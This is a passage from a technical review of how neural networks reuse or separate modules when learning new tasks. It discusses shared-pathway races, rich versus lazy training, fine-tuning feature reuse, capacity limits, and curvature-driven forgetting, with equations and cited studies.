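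This means that we can't judge from the arithmetic alone whether multiplication is similar to the adder's task, because that depends on which features the adder uses. For instance, an adder that worked with the logarithms of its inputs would be much more useful for learning multiplication than one that worked digit by digit.

### Paths that many tasks share

In the two-path illustration, the old path learned faster because it started stronger. A path can also learn faster because more tasks use it. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) derived this in *The Neural Race Reduction* for gated deep linear networks. In these networks, each unit computes a weighted sum, and switches turn whole pathways on or off for each input. The researchers set the switches in advance, and training adjusts only the weights.

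The gradient for a weight is a sum over all the active paths that run through it, so a weight on many paths gets more signal. Saxe and colleagues used a routing problem with ten sources of input and ten output targets, which makes 100 tasks, one for each pairing. The network could solve them with a separate hidden pathway for each task or with one pathway that all 100 share. If P tasks run through a hidden pathway, its weights follow

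τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² [S − B₂B₁²D].

Here B₂ is the strength of the hidden weights, B₁ is the strength of the input and output weights, M is the number of sources, and τ is a constant that sets the speed. S and D describe the data, and the bracketed term is the remaining error. The equation for B₁ has √P in place of P. If both pathways start from the same weights, the fully shared pathway's hidden weights therefore learn 100 times as fast as a dedicated pathway's, and its outer weights learn ten times as fast.

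When a network has both shared and dedicated pathways, gradient descent trains them to reduce the same error. The shared pathway removes most of that error before the dedicated ones have grown, so little error remains for them to reduce. Saxe and colleagues call this a race, which the shared pathway wins even though the loss doesn't explicitly favor sharing.

The shared pathway did not always win, because its lead was too small when training covered only a few of the targets for each source. It won reliably once training covered about 40% of them, and the network could then also handle pairings it had never seen. The same threshold appeared with 10,000 tasks built from images of handwritten digits and 1,600 built from CIFAR-10.

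A few months earlier, Pope (2022) proposed a similar idea for ordinary networks in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He argues that a circuit that gives correct outputs for many training examples is reinforced more often than one that works for a single example, and recovers faster when other training disturbs it. Pope had not tested the idea, and in the comments the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that once narrow circuits give almost the right answers, little gradient remains to build a general one. The race has the same weakness if the dedicated pathways get a head start.

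The race describes tasks that are trained together from the start. It suggests that a network learning addition and multiplication together would usually form one part that reads digits and use it for both. It is less informative about a network that can already add, because the old pathway's lead then comes from earlier training. Saxe and colleagues' switches also fix in advance which pathways can serve each task, whereas an ordinary network would have to learn this.

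### Rich and lazy training

The shared pathway dominated only if the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the network learned its training tasks equally well, but it used a separate internal representation for each source and failed on untrained pairings.

Researchers distinguish between two training regimes, rich and lazy. Small initial weights encourage the rich regime, in which training changes a network's internal features a great deal and they come to reflect the structure of the task. Large initial weights encourage the lazy regime, in which training barely changes the features because the random ones the network starts with are already varied enough to solve the task.

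The two-path illustration shows one reason this affects reuse. If the fresh path also began with a = b = 1, it would take half of the first change instead of 1%. A trained part's large advantage over untrained ones therefore depends on small initial weights.

### How fine-tuning reuses features

Fine-tuning starts from a network in which some features are strong and others hardly exist. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, work out which features a network will use for a new task when several combinations would fit the data. Their simplest case is a diagonal linear network, where each input feature has its own path, as in the two-path illustration. They pretrain it on one task, reset its output weights to a small size γ, then train it on another task.

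Among all the solutions that fit the new data, gradient descent ends at the one with the lowest total cost. If a feature had strength β_old after pretraining, then using it at strength β for the new task costs

s · q(2β/s), where s = |β_old| + γ² and q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

The formula gives a penalty of about 0.93 for using a feature at strength 1 if s = 1, meaning that pretraining had already made the feature strong. The penalty rises to about 8.6 if s = 0.01, meaning that pretraining had barely used it. The penalty is thus about nine times as large for a new feature as for an old one, and fine-tuning will add a new feature only if the old ones can't fit the data with a low penalty.

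The penalty also determines how many features the network uses. Splitting a task equally between two strong old features almost halves the total penalty, so the network tends to use many of them. With new features, splitting reduces the penalty by only about a sixth, so the network tends to add just a few.

Lippl and Lindsey confirmed both tendencies in simulations where a new task shared 20 or 30 of its 40 features with the old one. Fine-tuned networks needed fewer examples than networks trained from scratch, so they had benefited from the old features. They also did better than networks that could only change their output weights, so they had learned new features too.

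Lippl and Lindsey find an exact trade-off between reusing pretrained features and using few features. They measure how steeply the penalty on a feature rises with its strength in the new task (1 when the network favours few features, 2 when it has no such preference) and how steeply the penalty falls with the feature's strength after pretraining (0 when pretraining is irrelevant, −1 when it matters most). The two numbers always add up to 1, which they call a conservation law. Between these extremes, the network relies on a small subset of its old features, which they call nested feature selection. This differs from both the rich regime, where pretraining matters little, and the lazy regime, where the network has no preference for few features.

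Shrinking all the weights after pretraining can move a network into this intermediate regime. Doing so improved the fine-tuning of ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on 98 classes from CIFAR-100 and then trained to tell apart the other two. Activity in the fine-tuned network then occupied fewer dimensions, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining. Vision transformers, a different type of image model, showed this pattern without any shrinking, and scaling their weights up or down made them perform worse.

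In Lippl and Lindsey's analysis, a network trained on two tasks at once encodes similar but not identical features in entirely separate units, while fine-tuning can rotate an old unit to fit the new task. In simulations with closely correlated features, fine-tuning outperformed training from scratch at all sample sizes, but joint training did so only when examples were scarce. This fits the two-path illustration, because a network trained on both tasks has to keep both features and so needs separate units for them.

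However, Lippl and Lindsey scored the fine-tuned networks only on the new task, so a rotated unit counts as reuse even if it no longer serves the old task. Their theory for networks with nonlinear units also assumes an explicit penalty on moving the weights, because it is harder to work out what gradient descent does without one.

### Similar rules in people and networks

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested the old task as well as the new one. About 300 people and an equal number of small linear networks learned where six plants appear on a ring in summer and in winter. A fixed rule linked the seasons, such as every plant's winter position being 120° clockwise from its summer position. The learners then studied six new plants with the same rule (Same) or with the rule shifted by 30° (Near) or 180° (Far).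 Finally, they returned to the first six plants.

The networks given a Near rule learned it quickly, because most of the old solution carried over. But when they returned to the first plants, they applied the new rule instead of the old one. The networks given a Far rule made no progress at first, then learned it, and could still apply the old rule afterwards.

The hidden layers explain the difference. In the Same and Near networks, the angle between the directions used for the two sets of plants was 0°, so both tasks shared one plane of activity. In the Far networks, the angle was 90° and the number of dimensions in use had doubled. Their fresh module consisted of new directions rather than new units, and the initial delay was probably the time those directions took to grow from almost nothing.

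The geometry of the answers makes this less surprising. A summer and a winter position together have four coordinates, and each rule confines them to a plane in that space. Shifting the rule tilts the plane by half the angle of the shift, which is 15° in the Near condition and 90° in the Far condition. A network could therefore build almost all of a Near rule's answers from the old directions, but no part of a Far rule's. The experiment compares nearly aligned tasks with completely unrelated ones and leaves out the middle of the range, where Lee and colleagues' student split a task between two units.

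Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, a separate study of brains and networks. Their network showed interference when the two tasks depended on similar but not identical dimensions, but not when the dimensions were at right angles.

People in Holton and colleagues' experiment also transferred more and confused the rules more in the Near condition than in the Far one. Of the 80 people in the Near group who had learned the second rule, 38 applied it to the first plants ("lumpers") and 42 went back to the original rule ("splitters"). Lumpers lost less accuracy when the second task began (6 percentage points compared with 21) and were better at inferring a winter position they had never been shown. Splitters were better at remembering individual summer positions.

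Rich and lazy networks reproduced this contrast on the Near task:

| | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the new rule on the old plants | 100% | 20% |
| Accuracy on a winter position never shown in training | 94% | 59% |
| Angle between the two tasks' main directions | 0.5° | 75° |

Both kinds of network had the same task and the same number of units. They differed only in the scale of their initial weights, and this determined whether the two tasks shared directions. The lazy networks kept the plants apart from the beginning and had no general rule to carry over, so their separation wasn't a sign of better organisation. The comparison with people is based on behaviour and doesn't show that splitters' brains separate the tasks in the same way.

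In *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) used the same plant task to find out when building in the separation helps. They compared a single recurrent network with a modular one, in which one group of units received the first set of plants, another group received the second, and both shared an output layer. They multiplied all the initial weights by a factor γ, which they varied from large values (lazy learning) to small ones (rich learning).

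With large weights, activity spread over many dimensions in both designs, and neither showed much interference. With small weights, activity collapsed into a few dimensions, and the single network showed strong interference, especially in the Near condition, while the modular network showed little. The modular network's directions for the two tasks were closely aligned in the Same condition, further apart in Near and furthest apart in Far.

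A change in capacity doesn't explain this effect, even though separation mattered only when the tasks had few dimensions to share. Shrinking the initial weights doesn't remove any units, so the network had as much capacity as before, but training used less of it.

Korte and colleagues caution that γ also affects how easily a network trains, so the number of dimensions may not be the cause. They tested only one sequence of tasks, and they supplied the modules and the routing themselves. In the rich regime, their undivided network separated the tasks less clearly by similarity than the modular one did. Holton and colleagues' linear networks, by contrast, switched cleanly from one shared plane to two separate ones. How readily an undivided network forms a fresh module may therefore depend on its architecture as well as on the tasks.

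## Does a shortage of capacity make a network separate its skills or share them?

A shortage of capacity can favour a fresh module if one module is full, or shared weights if the whole network is full. Small networks often have both shortages at once, so it helps to begin with measures of capacity that an experimenter can count.

### Rank

The simplest measure of capacity is rank, the number of independent directions that a layer can carry. Suppose each input x consists of six numbers that vary independently, and a linear layer h = Wx maps them to three units. At least three independent changes to x then leave h the same, and no later layer can recover the lost information. If all six numbers vary equally, the best linear reconstruction from three units captures only half of the total variation.

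This limit applies only to what the units must represent at once. Suppose an old task uses three of the numbers, a new task uses the other three, and each example belongs to one task, with the other task's numbers set to zero. Three units can then represent whichever set is present, as long as the later layers also receive a marker of which task it is. The adder's 30 units have the same advantage, because no problem requires both a sum and a product. Whether a module is full therefore depends partly on how often its skills are needed at the same time.

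Rank also shows what forced sharing costs. Suppose two tasks each depend on one direction in the input, β₁ and β₂, both of length 1, and the inputs vary equally in every direction. The tasks share a single linear hidden unit but have their own output weights. If the angle between the two directions is θ, even the best setting of the hidden unit misses a fraction

(1 − |cos θ|)/2

of the combined variation in the answers. That is about 7% at 30° and 25% at 60°. At 90° it is 50%, so the network could drop one task entirely and do no worse.

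With two hidden units, the error can be zero at any angle, and each task can have a unit to itself. So one extra unit removes the need for tasks to share a unit, even when they are similar enough that examples of one could have helped the network learn the other.

### Superposition

Nonlinear networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. It works best when features are rarely present together.

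For example, suppose a network has one hidden dimension for two features, each of which is present 5% of the time with a value between 0 and 1. The network can compute h = x₁ − x₂, then read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. Both outputs are exact unless the two features are present together, which happens only 0.25% of the time if they occur independently. A network that stored only x₁ would miss x₂ whenever it was present. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is about 0.0008 with superposition and 0.017 when only x₁ is stored.

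Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the network allocates to it. If W_i is the vector that represents feature i, then

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)².

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the example, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or ½. If the network represented the second feature half as strongly, with W₂ = −0.5, the capacities would be 0.8 and 0.2. The total over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions, so once the total reaches that limit, the network can give capacity to a new feature only by taking some from the others.

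In their analysis, many features received either a full dimension or nothing, depending on how much they mattered to the loss. Sparser inputs led to more superposition. This suggests that a module has no fixed limit on the number of features it can hold. A new skill could displace whichever old features matter least, and if the old task is no longer in training, none of its features matter to the loss.

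### Storing and computing

A module also needs capacity to compute with the features it stores, and this can take much more capacity than storing them. The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a few hundred dimensions can in principle store a million features if only a handful are ever present at once.

What a network can compute is limited by its weights. If it has N weights of b bits each, the weights have at most 2^(Nb) possible settings, so the network can perform at most that many different functions. Now suppose a layer has to convert each of m features into another one according to an arbitrary codebook. There are m! possible codebooks, and a layer that could learn any of them would need

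Nb ≥ log₂ m! ≈ m log₂ m − 1.44m.

For a million features, this comes to about 18.5 million bits, or 1.2 million 16-bit weights. A layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs has only 90,000 weights, so it couldn't learn an arbitrary codebook for a million features, even though it might store them all. A module can therefore have enough room for a new skill's features but too few weights for the skill's computations.

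This minimum applies to arbitrary codebooks, and a function that follows a rule may need far fewer weights. In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. Each operation has 10,000 possible problems, and memorising either set as an arbitrary table would take about 66,000 bits. But when they used masks to find the weights each operation needed, multiplication used 3.8 times as many as addition. Two memorised tables should have needed similar numbers of weights, so the networks had probably learned regularities in addition that they didn't learn in multiplication. The share of a module that a skill fills therefore depends on the solution the network learns as well as on the number of possible problems.

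### Are language models short of capacity?

A large language model is almost always short of capacity for memorising its training text. A billion weights of 16 bits each can hold at most 2 gigabytes of information. OLMo-2-1B, which Li and Subramani followed through pretraining, is roughly this size. The first 32 billion tokens of its training text, only an early part of the training, come to something like 128 billion characters. Even if that text could be compressed to one bit per character, it would take up 16 gigabytes.

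A language model with no idle part may still be able to learn a new skill such as multiplication. A skill that follows a rule may need little space, and it can displace memorised details that do less to reduce the loss. The picture of 30 busy units and 70 idle ones fits such a model poorly, because its room for a new skill depends partly on what it can discard without raising the loss much.

The "curse of multilinguality" that Pfeiffer and colleagues describe could be a shortage of capacity, with too many languages sharing the same weights. But gradients can also conflict in a network with capacity to spare. Training wider models on the same languages and text could help distinguish the two explanations. The losses from adding languages should shrink as the models grow if the cause is a shortage, but extra width might help much less if the languages interfere for some other reason.

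Engineers can also create a shortage when they fine-tune a model. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. The adapter then has 131,072 adjustable weights, 0.8% as many as W₀. No matter how long training lasts, the adapter can change that layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. At 16 bits per weight, it can hold at most 2.1 million bits.

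An adapter can therefore be full while the model as a whole still has spare capacity. A new skill that needs more capacity than the adapter has must rely on features that the frozen weights already compute. A larger adapter could learn its own versions of more of those features, but training won't necessarily produce them.

### Learning from scrambled digits

Csordás and colleagues tested what a network does with spare weights by training it on a sequence of closely related tasks, one at a time. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. Along with the weights, they trained a mask to identify which weights the task used. They then froze those weights, reset the free ones to new starting values and moved on to the next task.

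The mask for a new task could include frozen weights, but training couldn't change them. So the network could reuse an old module unchanged or build with free weights, but it couldn't extend an old module.

In principle, each new task needed only a new first layer. Suppose the first layer computes Wx for an image x, and the next task rearranges the pixels into Px. If the new first layer has the weights WP⁻¹, it computes

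WP⁻¹Px = Wx,

and the later layers receive exactly the same values as before. Csordás and colleagues made sure this solution was always available by resetting the first layer for each task and never freezing it.

The later layers shared few weights between tasks until the free weights ran out, and then sharing became common. This happened earliest in the output layer, which had the lowest capacity.

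The simple capacity claim is that a network reuses a module until it is full and then builds a fresh one. Here the network did the reverse, using fresh weights until they ran out and then sharing old ones. The old later layers were not too full to serve the new task, because it required nothing more of them, but spare capacity was enough for the network to build another copy.

Some of this pattern would arise by chance. If masks were random selections of weights, they would overlap little with the old weights when 10% of the network was in use and a great deal when 90% was. The low sharing at the beginning therefore shows that training made little use of old modules, even when they could do exactly what the new task required, but not that training avoids them.

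Sharing also depended on how the masks were initialized. When Csordás and colleagues began each new mask with about an 88% chance of keeping an occupied weight and a 27% chance of keeping a free one, the later layers shared many more weights. So the network could reuse the old layers, but without that initial bias, training usually did not lead it to do so. The researchers suspect that ordinary networks have difficulty delivering new inputs to an old module in the form it already handles.

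Freezing the old weights limits how far the result applies to ordinary training. In the two-path illustration, the old path learned first because its weights were already strong, but frozen weights can't learn at all. Csordás and colleagues' experiment shows that a network will duplicate a module when it has room, but it doesn't show how often the network would do so if it could also change the old one.

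### When a module is full but the network is not

The most direct evidence for the capacity claim comes from networks with two built-in modules. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, gave such a network images of two digits. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. This requires information about both digits, but the modules can divide the work. Each module can recognise one digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

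The two modules were small recurrent networks of equal size. Béna and Goodman varied the number of units in each module, the number of connections between the modules, and whether each module received both digits or only one. After training, they froze the network and trained a separate probe to identify each digit from each module's activity. A specialised module contained much more information about one digit than the other.

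When both modules saw both digits, module size had the greatest effect on specialisation, which emerged as the modules became too small for either to identify both digits alone. Together they still had enough capacity for the task, and the capacity claim requires this combination.

Shrinking the modules reduced duplication. Large modules could each identify both digits, so the network contained two recognisers for each digit. With small modules, it was more likely to have only one. Low specialisation in the larger networks was therefore a sign of redundancy rather than of an efficient shared module. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the scrambled digits, where the network also built duplicates while it had spare capacity.

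The evidence for the capacity claim is still indirect. Béna and Goodman set the boundary between the modules in advance and trained both from the start, so neither module had an existing skill that learning a new one could disrupt. The experiment shows how two skills divide as they form, but not that a new skill would develop in an idle module once a trained module is full. The specialisation was also weaker than in networks where each module received only one digit.

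A shortage of connections had a different effect from a shortage of units. When each module saw only one digit, specialisation depended mainly on how many connections ran between the modules. With few connections, a module might have had enough units to identify the other digit but received too little information about it. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reported an earlier version with 100 units per module, in which two of the three measures began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the modules existed (fewer than 100 out of 10,000 in each direction). Isolation can therefore make modules specialise even when they are not full.

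Specialisation fell when Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often, because identifying one digit then gave a good clue to the other. Modules specialised more when the images were letters drawn from two separate sets. Béna and Goodman point out that recognising two different kinds of input also takes more computation. The effect of similarity is therefore hard to separate from that of capacity, because a module of fixed size runs out of capacity sooner when its tasks have less in common.

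*EMAN* (2026), which presents a system that can add capacity during training, also reports that the system shared the existing path when that path had enough rank and grew when it clearly didn't. But training sometimes changes a full module even when an idle one is available, as Lee and colleagues found when their two teachers were moderately similar.

### When the whole network is full

If no spare weights remain, a new skill has to use weights that already do something. This fits the late stages of the scrambled-digit experiment, where tasks began to share weights when the free ones ran out. Those stages also show that forced sharing can work well if the old weights happen to suit the new task. Sharing works less well in the calculation with one hidden unit, where two unrelated tasks share the unit and lose half of the combined variation in their answers.

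Experiments with small recurrent networks seem to contradict this. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network During Incremental Multi-task Learning*, trained networks of 64, 32, 25 or 16 units on up to 20 short tasks and measured how strongly the wiring formed clusters. They used the score

Q = (1/m) Σ_ij [A_ij − k_i^in k_j^out / m] δ(c_i, c_j),

where A_ij is the absolute size of the weight between units i and j, and m is the total over all pairs. The two k terms are the units' total incoming and outgoing connection strengths, and δ is 1 if the units belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Q is therefore the share of connection strength that lies inside clusters, minus the share expected if units with the same totals connected at random.

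In networks of 64 and 32 units, which performed well, Wu and Gu found no apparent relationship between the number of tasks and Q. In networks of 25 and 16 units, which performed poorly, training on more tasks produced higher Q. The difference was clearest with 16 units, where networks trained on only three tasks had much less clustered wiring than the other 16-unit networks.

A later and larger study, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), compared networks that learned a single task, several tasks at once, or several tasks introduced in stages. Multitask training increased modularity, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Introducing the tasks in stages produced the most modularity, and those networks also performed better than the others after the experimenters pruned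 some of their connections.

These networks became more modular when the whole network was short of capacity, not just one part of it. But a cluster might perform a step that many tasks use, so clustered wiring doesn't mean that each task has its own cluster. Wu and Gu suggest that modular wiring lets a network reuse its limited circuits efficiently. If so, the wiring could become more modular while the tasks shared more of it.

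Béna and Goodman's networks show how far wiring and function can diverge. Each of their modules has n² internal connections, and a fraction p of the n² possible connections runs in each direction between them. The share of connections inside the modules is 1/(1 + p), compared with ½ if the connections were random, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

The maximum value of Q is 0.5. Q is already 0.41 at p = 0.1, but the study found only weak specialisation even in networks with Q above 0.4.

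A network can also have a low Q and still keep its skills separate. Saha and colleagues found networks whose skills used the same units but separate directions in the activity. Wu and Gu's larger networks could have separated their tasks in this way without forming clusters. To find out, an experimenter would need to ablate clusters and directions in networks of each size and measure the damage to every task.

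The order in which connections appear also affects Q. Wu and Gu compared two kinds of network, each with 84 units. One kind began with 800 connections, while the other began with none and gained ten every 500 batches of training until it also had 800. The growing networks had more modular wiring under all three rules for placing connections. Both kinds finished with the same number of units and connections, so their final capacity can't explain the difference. However, the growing networks had fewer connections for most of their training, so an early shortage might have had a lasting effect.

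According to Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Wu and colleagues also kept the learned pattern of connections, reset the weights and trained again. The pattern improved later learning, particularly under capacity constraints. This makes it less likely that the clusters were only a side effect of the network failing at its tasks, but it doesn't show whether the tasks used separate clusters.

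### When neither is full

Networks can also separate skills when they have plenty of room, as they did in the early scrambled-digit tasks. The lazy networks studied by Korte and colleagues and by Holton and colleagues kept tasks apart because their initial weights were large. They had at least as many units as the rich networks that shared skills across tasks.

Shi and colleagues changed how much a network of fixed size separated its skills by adding a penalty on its weights. The network had three hidden layers of 300 units and learned five functions of the same two binary numbers at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The loss was the average error on the five functions plus a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights. Such a penalty tends to push weights that contribute little all the way to zero.

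After training, they removed each weight in turn and measured how much the output for each function changed. They then scored how far a weight's importance was concentrated on one function. If p_r is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to function r, the score is

z = (Σ_r p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight scores 1 if it matters to only one function, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 0 if it matters equally to all five. The score M for a whole layer is an average of z in which more important weights count more.

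To follow M during training, they used an estimate of each weight's importance that took less computation. Without a penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three sets of hidden-layer weights. In the deepest set, a penalty of strength 1 raised it to 0.48 and a penalty of strength 5 raised it to 0.88, but increasing the strength to 10 had no further effect. The weights nearest the input remained comparatively unspecialised, so the network still shared its early processing. This resembles Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that image classifiers reuse their lower layers and change mainly the higher ones.

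The penalty didn't remove any units, but it discouraged the use of each weight, so it arguably created a different kind of shortage. When Shi and colleagues instead penalised the square of each weight, which shrinks weights but usually doesn't set them to zero, the later layers were less specialised and each function used more weights, so shrinking the weights was not enough to have the same effect. They suggest that the later layers separate more easily because their features overlap less between functions, so the original penalty can remove connections that matter little to one function without harming another.

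Separated parts could still be reused. Shi and colleagues extracted the weights for addition and multiplication, fed the sum a + b and the number a into the multiplication part, and obtained a(a + b) without retraining. At penalties of 5 and 10, the combination did at least as well as the full network. But they connected the parts by hand, so the test doesn't show that the network's own solution for a(a + b) used its addition weights.

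The networks learned all five functions together from the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a network that can already add starts learning to multiply. Each function also had its own output units, which may have made the later layers more likely to separate. These output units can't explain the effect of the penalty, though, because the networks trained without one had the same output units and separated their functions much less.

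## Does a function become harder to extend as it grows complicated?

Networks sometimes separate their skills even when they have room to share, so a lack of capacity can't be the only reason for a fresh module. According to the complexity claim, another reason is that the old function has become hard to change without damage. Testing this requires measuring how complicated a function is, and "complicated" can mean at least four things.

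### Four meanings of "complicated"

A function might be complicated in the sense that small changes to its weights greatly impair its performance. The curvature of the loss measures this sensitivity. Moving the weights a distance δ from a minimum of the old task's loss, in a direction with curvature h, raises that loss by about ½hδ². Experimenters can estimate the average curvature by adding random noise to all the weights and recording how much the loss rises.

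The curvature of the loss depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. Suppose a network outputs abx, the right answer is x, and x is usually about 1. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give identical outputs. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1 along each weight at the first setting, but 0.01 along a and 100 along b at the second.

A function might also be complicated because it uses many independent directions of activity. Researchers can count these directions fairly easily, but the total depends on how weak a direction has to be before they ignore it.

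Description length is harder to measure. A function is complicated in this sense if even the shortest program that computes it is long. No general method can find the shortest program, but compressing a network that computes the function gives an upper limit on that program's length.

Finally, features that should be independent may be entangled, so that changing one also changes others. The ablation scores of Saha and colleagues partly measure this entanglement, but an experimenter has to know which two functions to compare.

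These meanings can conflict. An adder that stores every sum in a table has a longer description than one that uses a compact rule, so it is more complicated by that measure. Yet the table is easier to change without damage, because training could change one entry and leave the rest alone, while a change to the rule's step for carrying a digit would spoil every sum that needs carrying.

### How curvature could redirect learning

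The complexity claim is easiest to work out in terms of curvature. Suppose the old task depends strongly on one direction in the space of weights and only weakly on another, fresh direction. If training moves the weights by x in the old direction and y in the fresh one, the loss on the old task rises by

½(100x² + y²).

The new task depends on both directions equally, with a loss of ½(2.01 − x − y)², so it pulls on both with the same force. The weights settle where the old task pushes back just as hard in each direction:

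100x = y = 2.01 − x − y.

The solution is x = 0.01 and y = 1. The fresh direction therefore takes 1/1.01, or 99%, of the change.

This split takes time to develop. The old task's loss has no slope at its minimum, so the first training step moves the weights equally far in both directions. The weights then stop moving along the old direction almost immediately but keep moving along the fresh one.

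The new task may also pull unequally on the two directions. In the two-path example, the old path initially changed 99 times as fast as the fresh one because its weights were stronger. If the new task pulled with a force of 99 on the old direction and 1 on the fresh one, the weights would move 0.99 along the old direction and 1 along the fresh one, so the difference in curvature would barely favour the fresh direction.

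As in the two-path example, training also has to keep protecting the old task. Without the old examples, the weights move by about 1 along both directions, and the loss on the old task rises by about 51 instead of 0.5. Elastic weight consolidation can replace the old examples because its penalty on each weight acts like curvature.

Curvature matters less if the fresh direction has no effect on the old task. Training on the new task then keeps changing the weights until y = 2.01 and x has returned to zero, whether the curvature in the old direction is 100 or 1. With enough training, a simple old function therefore ends up as unchanged as a complicated one. Complexity can affect the final arrangement only if something discourages using the fresh direction, such as a penalty on large weights, or if training stops early.

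A very simple function can also have high curvature. For example, a single weight that multiplies an input of 10 has a curvature of 100.

### Longer training and fragile weights

There is some evidence that functions become more fragile as a network learns more. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After they fine-tuned both to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of instruction-following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

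The checkpoints came from a single training run in which the step size gradually fell, so they differed in more than the amount of training. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and reduced the step size to zero in every case. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it, and the same was true of fine-tuning with a fixed step size. They call this growing vulnerability progressive sensitivity.

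A smaller step size during fine-tuning reduces the damage but can also limit what the model learns. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best step size for each new task, long pretraining eventually worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and its performance on the new task itself for two.

Their theoretical model connects fragility to the number of active dimensions. It is a linear network with two layers that learns the strongest features of its task first and the weaker ones later. Suppose there are d possible features and every weight receives noise with variance γ². Learning another feature of strength σ then changes the loss after noise by about

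(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Learning the feature improves the network's predictions but also adds something that noise can damage. If d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength 1 reduces the loss after noise by 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 increases that loss by 0.06, so the network would withstand the noise better if training had stopped before it learned the feature.

This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that a function becomes more fragile as it gains detail. But the fine-tuning task in the model uses the same directions as the pretraining task, and any feature that pretraining left at zero stays at zero. The model therefore can't learn the new task in a fresh module, so the theory can't show that fragility redirects learning to one.

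Springer and colleagues didn't see the decline in models with 7 billion weights, which they tested up to 3 trillion training tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger models may not have trained long enough to show it.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests the role of curvature more directly. It compares models pretrained with a standard method to models pretrained with a method that favours weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low. With 60 million weights and 192 billion tokens of pretraining, the second group forgot less on all five fine-tuning datasets at the same performance on the new task. Its pretraining loss was no better, so better pretraining performance doesn't explain the difference.

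This is good evidence that lower curvature reduces forgetting. It also weakens the link between curvature and complexity, because the two kinds of model had learned from the same text about equally well. They probably differed in how their weights implemented what they had learned, as in the example with a and b.

### Pretraining and scale

Pretraining often makes new skills easier to add, even though a large pretrained model already performs a vast range of functions. This suggests that complexity alone does not make a function hard to extend. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites a finding by Mehta and colleagues that pretrained models forget less than randomly initialised ones because their weights lie in flatter regions of the loss.

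Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers a new task needs. Instead of training every weight, they trained a short list of numbers z and used a fixed random matrix P to spread its effect over the whole network:

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the set of pretrained weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of z that comes close to the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with more than a hundred million weights, 200 numbers were enough to reach 90% of full performance on a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning. Pretraining lowered the intrinsic dimension, and larger models tended to have a lower one after the same number of pretraining steps.

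Since a random choice of 200 directions contained a good solution, there must be many good solutions near the pretrained weights. Some of them may avoid the directions that old skills depend on most. But intrinsic dimension is based only on performance on the new task, so a low value doesn't show that the model keeps its old skills.

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy models lost on an old task after learning a new one. They fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on five classes of photograph and then on five others. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. The larger model also learned ten tasks in a row, each with ten classes, and lost only 1.8% per task on average.

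Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones didn't clearly forget less, so size alone did not produce this benefit. Pretrained networks forgot less even when the experimenters stopped their training on the first task early to match the other networks' accuracy.

Ramasesh and colleagues found a possible reason in the networks' features. Representations of different classes overlapped less in pretrained networks than in ones trained from scratch, and less in larger pretrained networks than in smaller ones. They measured this before training on the second task began, so the networks already represented the new classes in directions largely separate from the old ones. The separation therefore can't have been a response to damage from the new task.

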